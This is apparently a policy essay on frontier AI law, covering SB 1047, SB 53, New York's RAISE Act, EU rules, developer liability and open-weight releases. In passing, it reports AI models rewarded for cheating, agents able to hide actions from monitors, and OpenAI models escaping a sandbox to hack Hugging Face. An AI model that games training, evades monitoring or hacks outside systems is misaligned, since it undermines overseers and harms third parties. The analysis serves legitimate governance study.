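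The European notification requirement is lighter because the Commission does not have to approve anything. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will pass them. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run, so the notice may be due before training starts. From the notice, the Commission learns which company to question, and about which model, months before it might otherwise find out.

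Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more duties. They write a safety framework, run quick tests at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, and continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. The practical effect depends on the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the EU rules and California's SB 53, applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases". OpenAI has other policies for training, but this is a narrow reading of duties meant to cover a model's whole life.

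Amodei would go further than the Code and require by law a risk assessment before each training run. He would also block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to research its successors for 14 days, except on safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Researchers can use this waiting period to study a model that already exists, so they don't have to predict what an unbuilt one could do.

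### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions to develop a model, including training it, as well as to deploy it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the context is the developer's own computers. The developer can therefore argue that those computers would contain even a dangerous model, which is easier to support in advance than a claim that the model will be harmless.

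OpenAI's guidelines call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They do not cover pretraining either, so they would begin later than SB 1047's duties.

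The documents would have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Staff would look for flawed training tasks that reward the model for cheating, and would track whether it recognises that it is being tested. They would use copies of the model saved during training to attack their own isolated environments, so that they find gaps before the finished model does. They would also store records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

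The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

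This is a duty to obtain permission, but the people who grant it work for the company that wants to train the model. The individual vetoes help, since the others cannot outvote a cautious reviewer, but outside checks would still matter. Before OpenAI published the guidelines, METR and Redwood Research had begun a pilot review of its internal systems, and in October they disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have been wrong. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

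Mowshowitz was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, so its first safety cases may have been fairly basic. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage and considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. It also acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

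### Bills that would pause development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban both the development and deployment of superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, described the bill as forthcoming. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

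The permanent ban would require developers to predict, before training, whether a model would meet the sponsors' definition. That definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The penalties for attempting to break the ban include up to 20 years in prison. The pause avoids the need for prediction by stopping all advanced development, but it would also stop harmless projects. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for the agency's rules, so the pause could last for years.

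Amodei supports blocking some training runs but opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The sponsors propose to address this through international agreements and export controls. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly called for an international body that could inspect and audit projects above a threshold of ability or computing power. Neither approach would work well without China's cooperation, and an American pause might begin long before any agreement.

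Another bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt building and upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The bill would limit the growth of computing power but would not stop a company from training a dangerous model on the chips it already had.

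### A month before a large run

Suppose a company plans to pretrain a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H100, the run would take 87 days and cost about $417 million. The company's previous model could find weaknesses in software but could seldom exploit them without help.

A month before training starts, a careful developer would cut the training cluster off from the internet and decide who can copy the weights. It would have its strongest existing model try to escape in a setting where success could not hurt anyone. It would also test the shutdown procedure on a small run and name the people who can order a shutdown outside working hours. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and the developer could adopt the same rule.

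The company would then forecast the model's abilities. Its staff might use small models to predict the final loss within a narrow range, but they could predict hacking ability only within a wide one. If the last model completed 30% of a set of difficult attacks, they might expect the new one to complete between 40% and 80%. The company should choose security suited to a model that completes 80%, because it could relax unnecessary controls later but could not take back stolen weights.

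Testing at every doubling of compute would mean tests on about days 5, 11, 22 and 43, and again at the end. The last gap is the longest, so the company might add a test around day 65. It would write down beforehand which results would make it stop the run. Tests on saved copies can underestimate what the finished model can do, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of training, which tends to improve performance. The company would therefore set its limits somewhat below the level that worries it and require a new review before reinforcement learning.

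Suppose the security team asks for two more weeks to finish isolating the cluster. If all the chips stood idle, the delay would cost about $67 million. Under Hand's comparison, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of a $10 billion harm by more than 0.67 percentage points. Anthropic continued smaller research during its own delay, and if this company could recover 70% of the cost of the delay in the same way, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough.

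The company could instead start training on time and finish isolating the cluster by day 14. By then it would have done about a sixth of the training, and anyone who stole the weights would probably get nothing better than the best models already available to download. Starting on time would be reasonable if theft of the unfinished weights were the only danger. But an intruder who got in during those two weeks might stay hidden and take the finished model in the third month. The company should therefore wait unless its security team could be confident of finding such an intruder when it isolated the cluster.

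## Responsibility for what others do with a model

Isolating a training cluster is the developer's job, because nobody else can do it. Responsibility is harder to assign after a model is released, because many of the catastrophes that legislators fear would also require a criminal or a careless user. Critics of SB 1047 argued that the law should target those people rather than the makers of general-purpose tools.

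### The case against a duty on developers

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Their example is a phishing email that tells the recipient about an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. The text is ordinary, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns general laboratory work.

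Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, made a similar argument against SB 1047 in Time. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. Ng would therefore regulate the blender and not the motor. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that an open model is like a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

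McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers, too, traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speeds and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" safety of a frontier model, which developers assess without a particular application in mind. Newsom (2024) took the downstream view in his veto message, objecting that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

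The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that creating biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks are already crimes. It also argued that American regulation of technology usually begins when a product reaches consumers.

These arguments are convincing for everyday misuse but weaker for catastrophes. A motor is a small, easily replaced part of a bomb, but a model that guides a novice through making a pathogen may supply the expertise the novice lacked. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. OpenAI's 2026 finding that one of its models could help novices weakened that argument. Newsom's point about settings also works better for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, than for someone planning an attack in a rented garage.

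### Precautions that only the developer can take

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Unlike an email provider, a developer can choose the training data, protect the weights and decide who gets access first.

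Who gets access to a model first can matter a great deal. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to organisations that look after critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. When the company released a public version, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. A victim of a cyberattack could not have taken either precaution.

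Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They accept that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more about a user's intentions than a single request does. They would hold anyone who hosts a model to standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law makes the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply responsible for it. They think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost of misuse because they profit from beneficial uses.

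The dispute is partly about which precautions each party can take. Mozilla and its co-signatories wanted to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. On that principle, a hospital that uses a model to suggest doses should check them against its patients' records, which the developer has never seen. The developer should test whether the model can attack a power grid, because the hospital has no way to find out.

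Punishing the user is still necessary but would not be enough after a catastrophe. A person who killed thousands of people could not compensate the victims' families, and investigators might never identify whoever launched a cyberattack from abroad.

### When negligence law blames the enabler

Courts have long held people liable for carelessly making it easy for someone else to do harm. An article in Lawfare notes that a developer's existing duty of care applies to storing and releasing models as well as developing them.

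Two decisions of the California Supreme Court show when the duty applies. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left her key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured someone. The court held that she was not liable for the thief's driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer and abandoned it when they could not stop it. It crashed through a house. The court held that the bulldozer's owners had a duty to guard against such meddling, because the machine was unusually dangerous in unskilled hands and likely to attract curious people.

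Most AI models, like cars, have legitimate uses but can be misused. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He thinks almost any court would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing such a model. He quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of American tort law, which notes that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Judges rule this way to protect ordinary commerce from claims about what customers do later.

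A model that can take over a power grid on its own is closer to the bulldozer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law covers a developer that carelessly hands a highly dangerous model to the wrong people, even if the model works as intended. In the hard cases in between, a judge would have to consider how much the model adds to an ordinary person's power to do harm and how easily the developer could have screened its customers.

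Some critics thought SB 1047 went further than negligence law. Fei-Fei Li wrote that it would hold the original developer liable for misuse it could not predict. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that this did not match his understanding of the bill. Li was right that the developer could be sued after someone else's crime, but the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties, not just that someone had used the model to commit a crime.

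### Causation through someone else's crime

Under the usual test of causation, called the "but-for" test, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Even if the plaintiff shows this, the developer may argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts generally reject that argument if the risk of such a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. For example, a company that leaves a model's weights unprotected cannot easily argue that their theft was unforeseeable.

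The but-for test is difficult to apply when a criminal could have found help elsewhere. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with public sources and a 10% chance with a developer's model. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is (10 − 2) ÷ 10, or 80%, assuming that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. That is enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff has to show only that causation is more likely than not. But if a rival company's model would have given the group a 7% chance, the figure falls to 30% and the claim may fail. If several companies carelessly release similar models, each can argue that the group could have used another company's model instead.

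Narayanan and Kapoor use the same comparison, which they call marginal risk, to judge whether releasing a model is dangerous. It is sensible for a developer to make this comparison before release, but it works less well in court, where it could excuse every company in a careless industry. Courts have special rules for cases in which either of two wrongs alone could have caused the harm, but it is unclear whether those rules would apply to a model the criminal never used.

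SB 1047 partly closed this gap. The final text from the California Legislature excluded harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model". A developer could therefore have argued that the information was available in a textbook, but not that it was available from a rival's covered model. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have settled a case about a model that carried out an attack itself.

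The bill also excluded harm unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had "caused or materially enabled" it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have applied the but-for test here. The word "materially" would probably have excluded trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's notes.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, had a more detailed test for harm inflicted by another person. It required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The second condition could be very demanding. If one user in ten million attempts an attack, misuse by any particular user is extremely improbable,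 but a developer with 100 million users should expect about ten attempts. The Act did not specify whether to judge probability for each user or across all users.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to assess and report the risk that their activities will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. A contribution can be material without being the main cause, so the phrase covers help given to a criminal. These laws do not use the phrase to decide who pays the victims.

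### Who answers for a modified model

Other companies often change a model before anyone misuses it. SB 1047 called most copies and altered versions "covered model derivatives" and left the original developer responsible for them. A company that did enough fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model. The final text set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

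The table applies these rules at the chip speed and the $2 hourly price assumed earlier for an H100.

| Change to a covered model | Cost of the computing | Status under the final text | Who had a developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a connection to tools or other software | Little or nothing | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tuning with up to about 7 × 10^24 operations | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model, read literally | The original developer, for its own model |
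| Fine-tuning with between about 7 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million to $42 million | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more | $42 million or more | New covered model | The company that did the fine-tuning |

The second row looks like a drafting mistake. In June 2024, the bill counted any fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold as a derivative (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Legislators added the $10 million figure in August, and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes the change as relief for people who spend less than that on fine-tuning. But legislators also put the figure into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition then excluded a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals, which is one of the most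 likely ways to misuse an open model.

A court might have corrected the mistake, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. The original developer also had to test for the risks of post-training modifications, so it could not have ignored cheap ones altogether.

Even before the amendments, the safety duties fell only on developers. A small change to a covered model could produce a derivative, but it did not make someone a developer. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to claim in August 2024 that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Start-ups had better reason to worry that the companies whose models they used would stop sharing them.

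Computing power is a poor guide to who made a model dangerous. Suppose a company spends $30 million fine-tuning a downloaded model on virology. The company chose the subject and knows the results, but SB 1047 would have left its duties with the original developer, which might not know about the project. The company would still owe the ordinary duty of care. A better rule might also have made a modifier responsible if it deliberately added a dangerous skill or removed a safeguard, however little it spent.

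Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's 3 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, it is about 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's threshold would have stayed the same unless the state changed it.

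New York's legislators dropped the separate rule for fine-tuning. National Law Review's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) lists the absence of liability for companies that post-train frontier models among the features that appear designed to answer criticism of SB 1047. The change protected start-ups that adapt other companies' models. It also let a company that had never trained a frontier model spend $80 million modifying one without having any duties under the Act. The original developer remained subject to the Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases until the March 2026 amendment.

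### What the shutdown clause covered

Open-weight release is the hardest case for a duty on developers because they cannot control or recall copies of the model. Many critics of SB 1047 therefore focused on its requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

The AI Alliance objected in an early statement that the clause would require developers to halt every derivative model, and that the bill did not explain how they could do this once others had downloaded the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, replied that the bill was never intended to make a developer shut down other people's copies. According to the newsletter Transformer, Wiener also told a meeting that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession, and he promised an amendment to clarify this.

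The June text did not clearly exempt downloaded copies from the shutdown requirement. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the control condition applied only to the derivatives. The Assembly committee's staff nevertheless assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The staff had the better reading, because the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the clause covered a downloaded copy only if the developer controlled it. The final text removed the doubt by adding the same condition to covered models.

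The final bill could still have affected some open models through companies that rented out computing. It would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, including machines that were running a covered model rather than training one. It would not have affected a person using a downloaded model on a few chips.

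Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. This is a fair objection to hidden controls inside the weights, but the bill did not require them. A company that hosts its own model can stop it by turning off the servers.

### Reasonable care before publishing weights

The bill's other duties were a bigger obstacle to open release. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, including those it did not control, from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and could not publish a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued in July 2024 that Meta probably could not stop people from fine-tuning away its models' refusals, so it might be able to comply only by withholding the weights.

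Evidence since then supports the concern about refusals. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that people can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, and can use open-weight models unmonitored. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If the developer publishes the weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with the other 999.

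Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to give longer-lasting protection than adding refusals afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models withstood much longer attempts to teach them the missing knowledge than models whose safeguards were added after training, and they performed about as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and filtering out knowledge of hacking would be harder because defenders and ordinary programmers need much of it.

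A developer can also test the most dangerous version of a model that others are likely to make. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own release, and later methods may make the same weights more capable. Even so, this kind of test covers the modified versions that criminals will use, which a developer would miss by testing an open model only as released.

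Reasonable care for an open release could therefore include filtering the training data, testing a copy with its safeguards removed, and comparing the results with those of models already available. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers, then publish the weights months later, once it had seen how people misused the model and defenders had repaired their software. If the risk was still unreasonable, the developer would have to keep the weights private. It should also leave a wider margin for error than it would for a hosted model, because it could not correct a mistake after release.

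Meta objected to bearing this responsibility in June 2024, complaining of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, answered in Government Technology that a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public without good justification should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences.

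Others worried about the companies and researchers who depend on open models. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times in its first few months. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren shared Li's fear that liability for misuse would stop developers from releasing open models. Even after the August amendments, Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models".

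Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped Meta from releasing a model, that was a sign Meta should have been stopped. This would be true only if companies could tell exactly what the law allowed. Understanding AI expected cautious lawyers to advise against releasing some models that were safe enough. It also doubted whether Meta could defend itself after a cyberattack by showing that the same model had helped many more people protect their systems. A court applying Hand's comparison would probably consider those benefits, but an express provision in the bill could have given open developers more confidence.

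The AI Alliance wanted developers' duties to end where their control ends. That is a good rule for duties to shut a model down or to keep supervising it. In 2025, the AI Alliance convincingly made a similar complaint about the RAISE Act, which would have required developers to report unauthorised use of weights they had already published. But a developer fully controls whether to publish the weights, so a duty of care can reasonably apply to that decision.

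After a model is published, the websites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it are better placed than its developer to act against misuse. A website could remove a version that someone had altered to help with attacks, and a cloud company could suspend a customer who used it. Neither could stop a person who had already downloaded the altered model and was running it on their own machine.

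## Publishing a safety plan instead of owing a duty of care

SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care over what other people might do with their models. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted after the veto impose no such duty. They require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but they let the developer decide how much care the plan requires.

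### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address. They include:

- how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents.

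The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risk. On that reading, a company could comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors. Gluck likewise notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test.

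A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, so a developer can weaken its framework and still comply.

When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

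SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". A court might therefore have to decide whether a company's statements were reasonable, but not whether its precautions were.

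Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, and large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Gluck's summary, the Attorney General can seek it only from large developers, so a smaller developer that never published its report would break the law without risking the fine. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. As under SB 1047, paying the fine could be cheaper than installing a promised $20 million safeguard, unless the state could count the omission as many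 violations.

The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But findings explain why legislators passed a law and do not create duties, so the Attorney General cannot fine a company for ignoring this one.

### The ban that New York removed

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and banned unreasonably risky releases, so a developer could follow its own safety protocol perfectly and still violate the Act.

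Governor Kathy Hochul sought the changes that removed it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, who introduced it in January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March. Her public reason was consistency. When she signed the original Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. Industry groups had also campaigned against the bill.

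Consistency is a good reason to use the same forms, definitions and deadlines in both states, but a weaker reason to drop New York's ban on dangerous releases. The ban required no extra documents, so a developer could have published one framework for both states and still been subject to it. The better argument for dropping the ban is that the Act never defined an unreasonable risk, so a company would have had to guess whether a New York court would find one in a model that was lawful to release in California.

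Lawyers took little notice of the change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact" and lists the new revenue test, the lower penalties and the later start date, but not the end of the ban. The ban was the main ground on which the state could have challenged the release of a model as too dangerous. Under the amended Act, the state has to show that the developer broke its own plan, misled people, or failed to publish or report something.

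Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. New York's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, according to Gluck. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, though they can still sue for negligence.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers complied with their own protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

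An auditor with access to test records can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Without an audit, the state would probably learn this only from a whistleblower or after an accident. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote, but if Illinois's auditors check each developer only against the developer's own framework, as the California draft proposed, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

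### A weak plan, followed exactly

Suppose Company A publishes a framework that covers all ten subjects. Under the framework, the company will ask each new model 100 multiple-choice questions to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the model gets at least 95 right, the company will block requests about certain pathogens. Its next model scores 93, so the company publishes the score and releases the model without the block. A week later, outside biologists find that the model can guide a novice through laboratory work that the questions didn't cover.

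Company A has probably complied with SB 53. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that a quiz this crude does none of these. If staff knew the quiz was useless and the company still described the model as safe, he could also call the description misleading. But if the company honestly reported the score and believed in the test, neither argument looks strong.

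Company B promises three rounds of testing by outside experts. Its model does well in the first two, and the company skips the third to meet a launch date. Company B has tested its model far more thoroughly than Company A, but it has broken its own framework.

| Law | Company A: weak plan, followed | Company B: strong plan, one round skipped |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Probably a breach of the duty of care | Probably a breach, because it did not follow its protocol |
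| RAISE Act as signed | Unlawful if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably a breach of its protocol, and unlawful on the same ground as A if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | Probably lawful | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first one |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Probably lawful, though an auditor might comment | A violation that an auditor would probably find |
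| Negligence, if someone is hurt | Probably careless | Careless only if a reasonable developer would have run the third round |

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it should promise less. Publishing the plan is supposed to discourage that, since customers, journalists and the company's own staff can compare it with rivals' plans. So far the effect seems weak. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. The institute campaigns for stricter rules. Competition may explain the retreat better than the law does, but publishing the promises did not stop the companies from changing them.

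### The record since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites rather than filing them with the state. The largest companies had already published voluntary versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a further document to comply with the law. The law's first effect was therefore to make existing kinds of promises enforceable.

It is harder to tell what developers have reported, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services need not begin giving the legislature anonymised yearly figures until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained at a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

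The first public accusation came within six weeks, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for any model with that rating, and argued that OpenAI had released this one without them.

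OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, only indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

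This dispute shows a problem with letting companies write their own rules. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they don't, a developer gains from vague drafting, because it can choose the easier reading after the model is ready. SB 53's rule on material changes is a partial remedy, because the state could argue that a new reading that removes a safeguard counts as a material change, which the company must publish and justify.

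OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's explanation is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. That description omits SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers, under which the state might have argued that the hack was reportable. But the office, which receives the reports, evidently did not read the clause that broadly.

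The law's reach was narrow partly because of late bargaining. One concession to opponents, according to the committee's staff in 2025, was that some kinds of incident would count only if they "actually result in harm". As a result, companies did not have to report many near misses, and the state had no clear right to be told about the first large one.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI proposed that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that definition. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data might not, so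 legislators would do better to drop the condition about confidential information.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers have a legal responsibility not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. It does not cite SB 53, but a breach of that law could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

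The older laws have some advantages for the state, because they could lead to court orders that cost OpenAI far more than a fine. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he is challenging. The penalty itself is only $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

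OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a poor defence if the whole industry has been careless, though it may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant.

### What a published plan can prove in court

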